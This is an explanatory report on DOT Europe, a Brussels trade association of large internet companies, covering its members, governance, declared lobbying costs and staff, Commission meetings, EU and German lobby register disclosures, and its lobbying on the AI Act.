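# DOT Europe: members, lobbying budget and EU Transparency Register disclosures

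## What DOT Europe is and what the EU lobby register requires

DOT Europe is a trade association in Brussels whose members are large internet companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and TikTok. They fund it to lobby EU institutions on laws governing online services. On its website, DOT Europe calls itself "a consensus based organisation", whose members agree on a collective stance on EU technology policy.

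The association dates from 2000 and was called the European Digital Media Association, or EDiMA, until it relaunched as DOT Europe in 2020. It joined the EU's lobby register under its earlier name on 1 February 2012. These dates come from LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe*, a copy of the association's register entry as of April 2024. LobbyFacts is a website where two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, store past and present entries. In the entry, the association lists 25 EU files on which it lobbies, including files on copyright, data protection, toy safety and artificial intelligence.

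DOT Europe may be changing its identity again. Its *2025 Annual Report* mentions a rebranding "scheduled to be launched in June 2026". The association's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *DOT Europe AISBL* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026 and still has the existing name and web address (AISBL is the Belgian legal form for an international non-profit association). A rebranding may change only the logo, so the launch could still have taken place, but this is unconfirmed.

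### Who runs the register and who has to be on it

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their aims, costs, staff and clients. The European Parliament and the European Commission opened it in 2011 as a voluntary scheme. EDiMA joined within the first year. Greenwood and Dreger (2013) report in *The Transparency Register* that entries at the time went online automatically, before anyone at the institutions had reviewed them, and that the equivalent of four full-time staff managed the database.

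The current rules are set out in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), when the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, joined as a third partner. The secretaries-general of the three institutions form a management board, and a joint secretariat does the daily work. A 2024 special report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that the secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022 for more than 12,000 registrants. By April 2026 there were 17,269 registrants, 4,112 of which had joined in 2025, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

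The agreement's title speaks of a "mandatory" register, which is true only in a roundabout way. The agreement is a pact between three institutions and binds nobody else, so an organisation that lobbies without an entry breaks no law. The institutions promise instead to close certain doors to anyone who has not registered, a principle they call conditionality. Each chooses its own doors:

- At the Parliament, an unregistered lobbyist cannot get a long-term access badge, speak at a committee hearing or take part in the informal cross-party "intergroups". Since July 2023 the same goes for co-hosting events on the premises or appearing at them as an active guest.
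- At the Council, an unregistered lobbyist cannot meet the secretary-general or the directors-general of the Council's own administration, attend its thematic briefings or speak at its public events.
- At the Commission, an unregistered lobbyist cannot meet commissioners, members of their cabinets (their personal advisers) or managers. An unregistered organisation also cannot take one of the expert-group seats that the Commission reserves for interest groups. DOT Europe holds a seat of this kind, on the Consumer Policy Advisory Group.

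The Commission has expanded its rule the most. At the time of the audit, the rule went no lower than directors-general, the top officials of each department. The auditors objected that this left out meetings with most staff and recommended extending the rule at least to directors. Under two Commission decisions adopted in 2024, it now covers "any Commission staff holding management functions", in the words of the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). These officials must also publish their lobby meetings, with minutes, within two weeks. Soler reported in the Euronews article *Big tech, banking, energy* that the number of officials required to publish minutes had grown from 400 to around 1,500; Kergueno puts the number of officials under the new rules at over 1,400.

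Kergueno counted 27,523 published Commission meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the entire previous five-year term. Much of that increase must come from the wider rule, so a rise in one organisation's meeting count after 2024 is weak evidence that it is lobbying more.

### What an association fills in

Most of the form is descriptive. An association gives its address, the people responsible for it, its goals and fields of interest, the EU laws it targets, its members, and the networks it belongs to. The system automatically adds seats on expert groups and the names of people with Parliament passes. In the April 2024 copy of its entry, DOT Europe entered a link to its own website in the members field. It declared no intermediaries, meaning consultancies, law firms or other bodies that it pays to lobby for it.

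The financial information a registrant must disclose depends on whose interests it represents. Companies and trade associations disclose what they spend on lobbying, including fees to intermediaries, according to slides by the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022). Consultancies disclose their revenue from each client. Bodies that represent no commercial interests, such as charities, disclose their funding. A charity must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of its budget, but a trade association that drew half its income from a single company would not have to mention it. DOT Europe therefore has to estimate its lobbying costs but does not have to disclose what each member pays in.

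Lobbying costs are the costs of "covered activities", which the 2021 agreement defines as activities intended to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. These include meetings, conferences, consultation responses, communication campaigns, position papers, draft amendments, opinion polls and commissioned research. The agreement excludes advice to clients on complying with existing law, submissions by a party to legal proceedings, and answers to "direct and specific requests" from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise.

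That last exemption leaves some room for judgement. According to DOT Europe's annual report, a Commission head of unit invited the association in September 2025 to provide input on a forthcoming data strategy. The reply could be classed as expertise provided on request or as lobbying, and DOT Europe itself makes the initial judgement when it estimates its costs.

It then picks one of 33 cost bands, because the register does not require an exact sum. The bands get wider as the amounts increase.

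| Yearly lobbying costs | Width of each band |
|---|---|
| Under €10,000 | a single band |
| €10,000 to €99,999 | €15,000, then €25,000, then €50,000 |
| €100,000 to €999,999 | €100,000 |
| €1 million to €2,999,999 | €250,000 |
| €3 million to €6,999,999 | €500,000 |
| €7 million to €9,999,999 | €1 million |
| €10 million or more | a single open band |

DOT Europe reported its 2023 lobbying spending in the €700,000 to €799,999 band. Its spending could rise by about 14 per cent, from the bottom of the band to the top, without changing the entry. If it were already at the top, spending one more euro would move it to the next band and look like an increase of €100,000.

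Every registrant that promotes its own interests or those of its members must disclose its lobbying budget by choosing a band, and the lowest band starts at zero. DOT Europe, for example, discloses a budget well under €1 million. Press reports sometimes get the threshold wrong, and Soler wrote that only organisations spending more than €1 million have to disclose their budgets. That figure is the cut-off in some NGO rankings of the biggest spenders, which is probably where the error began.

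On the registration form, an organisation enters each person who lobbies at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a full-time job, and the total is its number of full-time equivalents (FTE). A director at 50 per cent and two policy managers at 75 per cent each count as 2 FTE, although they are three people. The steps are coarse, so someone who spends 60 per cent of the week on lobbying has to be entered at 50 or 75 per cent.

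Registrants must update this information once a year, and the cost band covers their last closed financial year. The figures can therefore be out of date, since an association that files its 2023 costs in April 2024 can leave them unchanged until April 2025. If it misses the annual update, the secretariat first suspends the entry and then removes it. The European Court of Auditors found a lobbyist that had been removed this way in May 2020 and registered again a month later under a new number. Its earlier history no longer appeared on the public website. Archives such as LobbyFacts partly make up for such losses.

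### Why the members' own lobbying is not in the entry

Each entry covers the activities of one registrant. Google, Meta and the other members have their own entries, which cover what they spend on lobbying for themselves. Under the 2021 agreement, work that a member does exclusively on behalf of its association counts as the association's work. For example, if a Google employee presents DOT Europe's position on a draft law in the morning, purely on the association's behalf, and argues Google's own case in the afternoon, the morning's work belongs in DOT Europe's entry and the afternoon's in Google's.

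The rule's stated purpose in the agreement is to spare registrants unnecessary paperwork, and it also prevents the same hours from being reported twice. But DOT Europe's cost band doesn't show what its members spend in Brussels. Adding the members' bands to the association's could count some money twice. If a company includes its membership fee in its own lobbying costs, DOT Europe declares the same money again when it spends it.

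DOT Europe and its members can attend the same meeting. On 16 June 2022, Commissioner Thierry Breton discussed disinformation with DOT Europe and a group of other organisations, and LobbyFacts lists Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the participants. A total of meetings across the association and its members would count this one several times.

### Who checks the entries

Since 2021 the secretariat has screened applicants before their entries go live. It checks that the organisation exists, carries out relevant activities and has signed up to the code of conduct, which requires accurate and up-to-date information. Each year it then fully checks only some entries: those that fit its management board's priorities, those that drew complaints, and others as staff have time. The European Court of Auditors found that the secretariat checked an average of 34 per cent of registrants a year between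 2019 and 2022. From 2019 to 2021 it removed 24 per cent of the registrants it had checked, and in 2022 it removed 14 per cent. These are high failure rates for a database that people cite as fact, although some of those removed were ineligible and others had simply not updated their data.

The auditors also ran their own tests on the whole register and found duplicate registrations, missing mandatory data, and incomplete or inconsistent financial figures. The secretariat's software already flagged suspicious entries, but staff did not use the flags systematically. The secretariat can ask a registrant for documents supporting its cost estimates, but the agreement does not provide for routine inspection of accounts and leaves final responsibility for accuracy with the registrant.

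Anyone can complain about an entry, provided they give their name, supply evidence and act within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant then has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it in that time, the secretariat closes the case and the entry stays. An association that had understated its costs could therefore correct the figure after a complaint and face no further penalty. In more serious cases, the secretariat can remove the registrant, bar it from returning for up to two years and publish the decision.

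The EU cannot impose fines under its lobby register, because the agreement that governs it is not a law. Germany's lobby register is based on a statute that allows fines of up to €50,000 for deliberate violations. DOT Europe has been subject to the German rules since it joined that register in May 2026.

The EU rarely uses its stronger measures. The secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year between 2019 and 2022, nearly all after routine checks or missed updates. Complaints and investigations led to six removals and one ban in that period. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions, had by then found maladministration at the secretariat "for failing to carry out meaningful investigations", according to *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots*, the European Court of Auditors' press release on its audit.

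The auditors wanted the secretariat to have a plan by the end of 2025 for checking every registrant at least once every three years. The agreement was due for review by July 2025, and the 2021 text is still in force. The most visible reform since the audit is the Commission's new rule for its managers. Members of the European Parliament must now publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but they may still meet unregistered ones, which Kergueno calls one of the remaining "severe loopholes".

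### What the register leaves out

The register's largest gap is lobbying of national governments, which negotiate and vote on EU laws in the Council. A lobbyist who wants to change a draft law has good reason to visit ministries in Berlin or Warsaw, but the register does not record such visits. It is debatable whether the yearly estimate should include their cost, because the agreement defines lobbying by its aim of influencing EU decisions, but the only official contacts it names are those with EU institutions.

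DOT Europe lobbies member states on EU legislation. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register lists four legislative projects that all began at EU level, including the planned Digital Fairness Act on consumer protection. In its annual report, the association says it approached ministries and consumer authorities across the member states about that act. In September 2025 it also contacted ambassadors and attachés about the proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material.

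Some of those diplomats work at the permanent representations, the embassies that member states keep at the EU. The agreement lets governments apply its rules there, but they have pledged only that the ambassador and deputy will meet no unregistered lobbyists and will publish their meetings with registered ones. The pledge applies while their country holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency and during the six months before. In September 2025 it covered two of the 27 member states, Denmark and the country next in line.

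The agreement also does not cover spontaneous meetings, and the European Court of Auditors noted that emails and unscheduled phone calls do not count as meetings. When members of the Parliament publish meetings, they do so on the Parliament's own website and often list an organisation under a name other than its registered one, which makes the meetings hard to match with the register.

The cost band is a single total for the year. A consultancy must list the EU laws it worked on for each client alongside the revenue from that client, but a trade association reports the laws it worked on and its costs in separate, unlinked fields. Readers therefore cannot tell from DOT Europe's entry how much it spent on the AI Act and how much on toy safety.

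## The members and how they steer the association

The notes at the end of DOT Europe's press releases are the main dated record of its members. On 15 April 2024 it named 21 companies: Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Discord, Dropbox, eBay, Etsy, Expedia, Google, Indeed, King, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, Nextdoor, OLX, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Yahoo and X. On 13 June 2024 it announced that Alibaba had joined, bringing the total to 22.

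By 1 April 2026 the association was back to 21 members, according to its entry in the German lobby register (Lobbyregister), where it gave a total but no names. At least one company must have left since June 2024, and more than one if any others joined in the meantime, but it is unclear which. Nine companies had staff on the board in April 2025 and so were still members then: Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Expedia, Google, King, Spotify, X and Yahoo.

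### What kind of companies they are

The June 2024 list covers most kinds of consumer internet business.

| Business | American members | Members from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces and classified ads | Amazon, eBay, Etsy | Alibaba (China), OLX (Netherlands) |
| Social networks and messaging | Discord, Meta, Nextdoor, Snap, X | TikTok (China) |
| Search, web portals and browsers | Google, Mozilla, Yahoo | |
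| Devices, software and file storage | Apple, Dropbox, Microsoft | |
| Travel | Airbnb, Expedia | |
| Music and games | | King (Sweden), Spotify (Sweden) |
| Job adverts | Indeed | |

Seventeen of the 22 members are American, two are Chinese and three are based in Europe. Of those three, only Spotify is independent. Microsoft has owned King, the maker of Candy Crush, since 2023, and OLX belongs to Prosus, a Dutch company that the South African group Naspers controls.

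No member on the list is a small business, at least by the EU's definition of fewer than 250 employees. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, is probably among the smallest members and had several hundred employees. Mozilla is unusual because a non-profit foundation owns it.

No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or the French company Mistral, was a member in June 2024. X comes closest, because the AI developer xAI bought it in March 2025 and X still had a seat on DOT Europe's board in April. Several other members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, build large AI models alongside their main business.

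Six members are gatekeepers, very large platform companies with special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper may not, for example, use its platform to favour its own products over a competitor's. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, an investigation by Silva, Vranken and Bank for three campaign groups, lists seven gatekeepers: Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Booking.com. All but Booking.com were on DOT Europe's 2024 member list, as were two of Booking.com's main rivals, Expedia and Airbnb.

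### From company staff to a common position

The board consists of employees of member companies. DOT Europe's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Ana Perdigao of Expedia as president, and James Waterworth of Amazon and Karen Massin of Google as vice-presidents. Airbnb, Apple, King, Spotify, X and Yahoo held the other six seats, and Meta and TikTok had none. Spotify's representative, Olivia Regnier, joined in April 2025. Gatekeepers held three of the nine seats, or four if King counts as Microsoft's.

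This is best treated as the board of spring 2025. The board page in the *2025 Annual Report* has the same wording, but it is out of date. It still lists Constantin Gissler as director general, although his successor wrote the report's foreword. An editing note left on the preceding page, "The text was not updated - check the Word document", refers to the staff page.

On its team page, DOT Europe describes its officers as contributing "insight and resources" to the work programme, while the secretariat manages the association. The detailed work on each law happens in three working groups:

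- The Content group deals with what people post and see online. Its files include the Digital Services Act, the proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material, and media law.
- The User group deals with consumer and product rules, such as the planned Digital Fairness Act, toy safety and the AI Act.
- The Data group deals with privacy law and telecoms.

Secretariat staff run the groups. In 2024, one policy manager, Andrea Montarolo, led both the User group and the Data group. Officials sometimes attend the meetings. DOT Europe invited Peter Stuckmann, the Commission official responsible for the Digital Networks Act, to talk to members before the Commission had published its proposal, so a company in the Data group could question him directly.

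Once the members agree, the association adopts a position paper and the secretariat takes it to lawmakers. For example, DOT Europe adopted a paper on AI and copyright in November 2024 and published it in January 2025. Its main argument was that an existing exception for text and data mining in EU copyright law already covers the training of AI models and should stay as it is. When Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, produced a report on the subject, the association drafted a reaction in September 2025 and used it in meetings for the rest of the year.

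The secretariat sometimes even supplies legal text. In March 2024 it briefed staff of the Belgian government, which then held the Council presidency, on the child sexual abuse regulation and proposed an amendment. DOT Europe says a later compromise text reflected its suggestions, though lobbyists have an incentive to claim credit.

DOT Europe calls itself consensus-based, but on the page where it does so, it does not say whether a single company can block a position or whether a large majority is enough to adopt one.

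### What the members can and cannot agree on

Apple and Spotify have fought for years over app stores, yet both had people on DOT Europe's board in 2025. Apple takes a commission on many digital purchases in iPhone apps, and it long barred music apps from telling users about cheaper ways to subscribe. Spotify complained to the European Commission in 2019. In March 2024, when both companies were members of DOT Europe, the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion.

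The dispute has since moved to the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026, Apple lost a legal challenge to the act's application to its App Store and iPhone operating system, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). Two months later, the Coalition for App Fairness, which Spotify helped to found, and 17 other organisations argued in an *Open Letter* (2026) that Apple's new terms for app developers in the EU still fall short of the act.

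DOT Europe cannot side with both and seems to have stayed out of it. The Digital Markets Act is missing from the 25 files listed in the April 2024 register entry stored by LobbyFacts, from both annual reports, and from the four legislative projects in the German register. The act's age doesn't explain its absence, because DOT Europe still works constantly on the Digital Services Act, which the EU also adopted in 2022.

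I would not treat this as proof that the consensus rule is what keeps the association quiet.

The act places duties on only seven companies. Six of them belong to DOT Europe and have their own lobbyists, so they may never have asked for the association's help. The 25 files also include the Platform to Business Regulation, a 2019 law on how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them, even though DOT Europe has members on both sides of that law too.

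DOT Europe's annual reports also do not cover a similar dispute over browsers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publicly criticised Apple's browser rules in 2024. Open Web Advocacy, a campaign group, wrote in *Europe Rallies for a Free and Competitive Web on iOS* (November 2026) that no browser maker had yet been able to move its existing EU iPhone users from Apple's browser engine to its own.

DOT Europe wrote in its 2024 report that its "members hold diverse views on age assurance" (checking or estimating a user's age), but it did not say which members disagreed. In one public split, Meta has campaigned for app stores to check ages, which would leave much of the work to Apple and Google. The members agreed on principles such as privacy, affordability and a risk-based approach, which Meta and Apple could both accept because they leave open who must check ages.

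The association is left to argue about where and how lawmakers should decide. In April 2024 Gissler called for harmonised technical solutions across the EU and for industry to help design them. In 2025 DOT Europe asked lawmakers to keep age verification out of the child sexual abuse regulation and deal with it separately.

The association is much blunter when a law would burden its members as a group. It opposes any payment from online services to telecoms operators for carrying their traffic, "in any shape or form", and it has questioned whether the EU needs a Digital Fairness Act at all. It can also defend a few members without harming the rest. In the negotiations on child sexual abuse material, it argued that cloud providers should not be the main targets of orders to remove content, an issue that matters to Dropbox and Microsoft but hardly at all to Etsy.

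The association decides by consensus but can change its position, as it did on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In 2024 it told the Commission that the GDPR worked well and needed no revision. In June 2025 it updated that position to fit the Commission's plans for simpler rules, and by November it was drafting amendments on the definition of personal data and the legal basis for training AI models. Its 2025 report still lists "Focus on enforcement, not reform" among its GDPR requests.

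### The directors general

Constantin Gissler became director general in 2024. He had most recently led government affairs in Europe for Via, a transport technology company. Earlier, he had lobbied for Amazon, which now holds one of the association's two vice-presidencies. As a senior manager for EU public policy there, he concentrated on platform regulation and competition policy. Before joining Amazon, he worked for the law firm Mayer Brown, for a member of the European Parliament and for the German technology association Bitkom.

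Ben Brake took over at the start of 2026. According to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile*, he worked on the GDPR at the German justice ministry, then represented IBM's EU policy interests in Berlin, and later became a director general at the ministry for digital affairs and transport. DOT Europe states in the German register that he was a department head there until June 2025. It calls the ministry the transport ministry because a new ministry had taken over digital affairs in May 2025.

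So about six months passed between his government post and his present one. The child sexual abuse regulation, one of the four projects on which DOT Europe now lobbies in Germany, was already under negotiation while he was at the ministry. He is the only person the association names in the German register as lobbying directly. Nothing in the entry suggests that he broke any rule by changing jobs, but his knowledge of how the German government handles EU digital law is useful to his new employer.

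### Big Tech's lobby or the internet industry's voice

DOT Europe calls itself "the voice of the leading internet companies in Europe". This is accurate if "in Europe" means where the companies do business, but it could mislead readers into thinking the companies are European, when 17 of the 22 members were American.

Critics see DOT Europe as a Big Tech lobby, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl included it in their 2021 report on the industry's lobbying in Brussels. Silva and colleagues argue more generally that the largest companies use trade associations, think tanks and consultancies to repeat their message, so that officials hear it from many sources. They counted 48 registered Alphabet employees and 13 people from associations to which Alphabet belonged at a Commission workshop in March 2024 on how Alphabet, Google's parent company, was complying with the Digital Markets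 Act. The associations they name include DIGITALEUROPE but not DOT Europe.

Their harshest example, ACT, is a poor comparison for DOT Europe. ACT says it represents app developers, and it confirmed in 2023 that half its budget came from Apple. DOT Europe has never hidden that Apple is a member, and it listed all six gatekeepers by name under its press releases.

Sixteen of the 22 members were not gatekeepers, which supports the association's own description. The critics can point to size, since Amazon or Google alone is many times larger than Etsy, Nextdoor and Mozilla combined, and those two giants hold both vice-presidencies. The interests of the gatekeepers and the other members differ most over the Digital Markets Act, on which DOT Europe has apparently campaigned for neither side. A front for the gatekeepers would probably have attacked the act. But the silence suits the gatekeepers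 better than the other members, who might otherwise have had a trade association pressing for strict enforcement. Spotify has had to look to the Coalition for App Fairness for that support.

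## The money, staff and meetings it declares

DOT Europe declared EU lobbying costs of between €700,000 and €799,999 for 2023. It had four full-time lobbyists, three of whom held European Parliament passes. These figures come from LobbyFacts' copy of its EU register entry (number 53905947933-43) as of 23 April 2024. The costs amount to between €175,000 and €200,000 per lobbyist, so they probably include rent, events and other overheads as well as pay.

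That copy predates the declarations for 2024 and 2025. Germany's lobby register has figures for 2025, because DOT Europe had to describe its finances when it joined in May 2026.

### Costs and staff over the years

Older figures for DOT Europe's lobbying costs are now found mainly in campaign groups' publications. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Copyright Directive* (2018) gives a range of €300,000 to €399,999 for 2016–17, when the association was still called EDiMA.

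In September 2020, *Big Tech Lobbying*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, put the combined budget of four technology associations at €2.15 million. DigitalEurope accounted for €1.25 million and EuroISPA, an association of internet providers, for less than €10,000, which leaves about €900,000 for EDiMA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). A year later, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) used figures consistent with that remainder: €500,000 for EDiMA and €400,000 for CCIA.

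The table also gives two measures from LobbyFacts, the number of people holding Parliament passes on 1 December of each year and the number of high-level Commission meetings on record. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Declared EU lobbying costs | Lobbyists (FTE) | Parliament passes | High-level Commission meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | 3 | 10 |
| 2016 | €300,000–€399,999 (for 2016–17) | – | 2 | 4 |
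| 2017 | as above | – | 3 | 6 |
| 2018 | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | about €500,000 (inferred, possibly for 2018) | – | 3 | 1 |
| 2020 | – | – | 1 | 5 |
| 2021 | – | – | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| 2023 | €700,000–€799,999 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Declared costs roughly doubled between 2016–17 and 2023. Both figures are ranges, so the increase could be anywhere from 75 to 167 per cent before adjusting for inflation. The number of Parliament pass holders hardly changed. Passes are only a rough guide to staff, since a lobbyist who never visits the Parliament doesn't need one. The single pass at the end of 2020 probably reflects the pandemic more than the size of the team.

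The figure of four lobbyists may already have been slightly out of date in April 2024. Francesco Bondi, a policy manager, left that month, and his pass had ended by the 23rd. His successor arrived in the autumn.

### Five staff and €0 in Germany

In its German entry, the Bundestag record of 29 June 2026, DOT Europe reports three figures for 2025 that are hard to reconcile at first sight:

- membership fees of €740,001 to €750,000
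- 5.00 full-time equivalents working in lobbying
- €0 spent on lobbying

The spending field covers lobbying of German federal institutions, not work aimed at the Commission or the European Parliament. The full title of the law, which the German housing companies' federation GdW (2024) reprints in a guide to the register, refers only to lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. DOT Europe registered in Germany only in May 2026, so it may have spent nothing on lobbying there in 2025. The fees field covers everything the members paid in, whatever the association used it for.

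The staff figure is harder to explain. The declared spending appears too low to cover five full-time lobbyists, even though both figures cover the same year and the same kind of activity. Most likely DOT Europe entered its whole Brussels team under staff and only its German costs under spending. The association's 2024 annual report names a team of five: a director general, a director of policy, two policy managers and a communications manager. If so, the five people are comparable with the four in the EU entry, and the extra person is probably the communications manager, whose post was new in 2024.

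Even so, €0 may be slightly too low. DOT Europe approached ministries in 2025 about the planned Digital Fairness Act. If any of them was German, that work cost something, though perhaps only a few hours of one person's pay. DOT Europe kept the €0 figure when it updated the entry in June.

The only lobbyist it names in Germany is Ben Brake, who joined in 2026 and so was not one of the five in 2025.

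EuroISPA had a similar mismatch in the EU register. It declared less than €10,000 for 2018 while employing five people, at least three of them in charge of lobbying. LobbyControl asked the register's secretariat to clarify. The case was more suspicious than DOT Europe's because EuroISPA's low figure was for lobbying the EU, which was its main business.

### What the members pay

Membership fees are the only main source of income that DOT Europe lists in Germany. It reports no donations and no public grants above €10,000. The fees for 2025 average about €35,500 per member if divided among the 21 members it had on 1 April 2026, or nearer €34,000 if it had 22 members during 2025. Larger companies may well pay more than smaller ones, so few members may pay the average.

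The fees also allow a rough check of the EU entry. If DOT Europe's income in 2023 was close to its 2025 level, it declared at least 93 per cent of that income as lobbying costs. This is consistent with the entry, which lists every lobbyist, including the director general, as spending 100 per cent of their time on lobbying. An association trying to understate its lobbying costs would have assigned part of its rent and salaries to administration or member services. The two figures are two years apart, but nothing in them suggests that DOT Europe understated its EU costs.

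Neither register entry lists a large contributor. Trade associations do not have to name the companies that fund them in the EU register, so the EU entry does not show whether DOT Europe has any large contributors.

The German rules are stricter. *Umfrage Lobbyregister 2023*, a 2023 presentation by the transparency alliance Allianz für Lobbytransparenz and the political consultants' association degepol, lists a 10 per cent threshold for disclosing donations among the changes in that year's reform bill. DOT Europe received no donations, but the law also appears to require the names of members whose fees exceed both €10,000 and 10 per cent of total membership fees.

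If so, and if DOT Europe filled in the form correctly, no member paid more than about €75,000 in 2025. This would rule out an arrangement like ACT's with Apple, but DOT Europe could still depend heavily on the largest companies as a group. If six gatekeepers paid €75,000 each, they would provide 60 per cent of the fees and the other 15 members would pay about €20,000 each. DOT Europe would not have to name any of them.

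### Paying outsiders for help

DOT Europe declared no intermediaries for 2023, and none for 2024 up to the April copy, but it has used them in the past. During the fight over the EU's copyright reform in 2018, the consultancy Red Flag designed several publicity stunts for the group, then called EDiMA. Vans with slogans against upload filters drove around outside the Parliament, and EDiMA served filter coffee under the motto "Filters for coffee, not the Internet". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Red Flag declared at least €100,000 for such work in 2017. That equals at least a quarter of the lobbying budget EDiMA declared for 2016–17.

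EDiMA also hired a consultancy in Ireland. In an undated return to the Irish lobbying register, the consultancy reports a meeting with a minister and the minister's special adviser on EDiMA's behalf (Lobbying.ie, *Instinctif Partners Public Affairs Ireland*).

In 2024 DOT Europe paid the law firm Wilson Sonsini to analyse the European Parliament's position on a draft law about how national authorities enforce the GDPR. The association wanted the analysis to highlight where the position conflicted with fundamental rights and with the GDPR itself. On 25 April 2024 it presented the findings to representatives of the member states in a webinar.

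Commissioned research counts as lobbying in the EU register if it is meant to influence a law, so Wilson Sonsini's fee belongs in DOT Europe's costs for 2024. If the firm only wrote the analysis and DOT Europe's staff used it to lobby, the fee looks like an ordinary cost, but the firm looks much more like an intermediary if its lawyers argued the association's case to officials. On a stricter view, a firm that drafts a paper to change a law is already lobbying for its client.

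DOT Europe does not say in its annual report who spoke at the webinar. Its April 2024 entry would not settle this either, because it covers 2023 costs. Nothing here points to a breach of the rules.

### Thirty-six meetings, or fewer

LobbyFacts lists 36 high-level meetings. Each is an entry that a Commission cabinet published, and some cabinets seem to have published the same event more than once.

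The clearest case is 16 September 2022, which has three entries for what was almost certainly one online meeting with Maurits-Jan Prinz, a member of Commissioner Thierry Breton's cabinet. Two list the product liability directive as the subject. The third has "(will follow)", which looks like a placeholder that nobody filled in.

The meeting on disinformation of 16 June 2022 appears twice, once for Breton and once for Vice-President Věra Jourová, with the same nine other organisations each time. Two entries for 7 March 2017 also list the same two advisers to Vice-President Andrus Ansip and the same subject, the Digital Single Market, which is the Commission's programme for removing online trade barriers within the EU, but these could have been separate conversations. If all three dates involve repeats, the real total is 32.

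Only six of the 36 entries were meetings where a commissioner was present. The rest were with cabinet members, and none was with a director-general. The busiest year was 2015, with ten entries. Six of those, all between 3 March and 29 April, were about the Digital Single Market.

DOT Europe reports far more meetings in its annual report for 2024. It counts 33 with Commission officials that year, nearly as many as LobbyFacts lists for the previous nine and a half years, plus 45 with members and officials of the Parliament and 30 with member states and Council officials. The total is 108, or about two a week. The LobbyFacts copy lists one high-level meeting in 2024, on 11 March, though it covers less than four months of the year.

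The rank of the officials involved probably explains most of the gap. In June 2024, for example, Agata Pavia, a Commission head of unit, and her team attended a meeting of the association's Data group to discuss online privacy rules. The Commission's publication rule did not yet cover officials of her rank, so nobody had to disclose her visit.

The 33 meetings are DOT Europe's own unaudited count, and the association does not define a meeting. On the same page it reports 446 "stakeholder meetings", more than eight a week, without saying who the stakeholders were or whether the 108 are among them. Integrity Watch EU is a better source for meetings since the rule changed. Kergueno describes it as a search tool that lets anyone look up an organisation's published meetings.

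### The comment in the 2025 annual report

DOT Europe's 2025 annual report has a similar page of meeting counts, with a reviewer's comment still on it: "I would delete this page since the figures are made up". The unnamed reviewer suggested using a collage of photographs of speaking events instead.

The association attached this version to its German register entry on 29 June 2026, replacing the 2024 report it had filed in May. It appears to have uploaded a draft by mistake. The file contains other editing notes, including one on the cover about the size of the logo. On the page about LinkedIn, DOT Europe reports 2,278 reactions in 2025, an increase of 8 per cent, but it gave the same number for 2024.

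"Made up" could mean that a designer put in placeholder numbers until the real ones were ready, or that someone guessed. Deliberate deception seems unlikely, since anyone trying to pass off invented figures would have removed the comment. DOT Europe does not appear to have publicly explained the comment or filed a corrected report. Until it does, the page's counts can't be used as evidence or compared with those for 2024.

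The comment is unrelated to the EU register, whose cost band and staff numbers come from a separate declaration. LobbyFacts takes its list of meetings from the Commission's web pages. The comment also doesn't refer to the 2024 meeting counts, although their page has the same layout.

DOT Europe put the report in the German register's field for annual accounts or an annual report, but the document contains no income or spending figures. It includes the association's LinkedIn follower count but doesn't explain how the association used roughly €745,000 in fees.

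### What the staff work on: the AI Act

Some of DOT Europe's work hardly appears in the register, such as its work on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. DOT Europe listed AI among its target files in April 2024, and the EU institutions had been negotiating the act since 2021, but none of the 36 published meetings has AI as its stated subject.

According to its annual reports, the association concentrated in 2024 and 2025 on the rules that fill in the act's details. The main one was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The code is voluntary and describes how developers can meet their duties under the act. DOT Europe responded to the Commission's consultation on the code in late 2024, then joined the drafting as one of nearly 1,000 participants. It also met Kilian Gross of the Commission's AI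 Office, who it says was leading the process. The association dates the finished code to June 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

It mainly asked that the code add no duties beyond those in the act. This matters because a voluntary code can become the standard that regulators expect companies to meet.

DOT Europe also wanted the transparency rules to protect trade secrets. Developers have good reason to want this, because details of how they build models could help competitors. But writers, musicians and publishers need some of the same details to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. In its 2025 report, DOT Europe acknowledges the creative sector's concerns about transparency and asks for "legitimate business confidentiality" to take priority.

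DOT Europe asked for later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which the act regulates more strictly because they can affect people's safety or rights. It argued that companies should not have to comply before the technical standards and official guidance are ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the act, partly to tie the deadlines to those standards. This matched DOT Europe's request, but it is weak evidence of influence because other industry groups also wanted a delay. DOT Europe claims more direct success with the Polish government, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025. It says the presidency took up several recommendations from its study on simplifying EU digital law, including a call for guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together.

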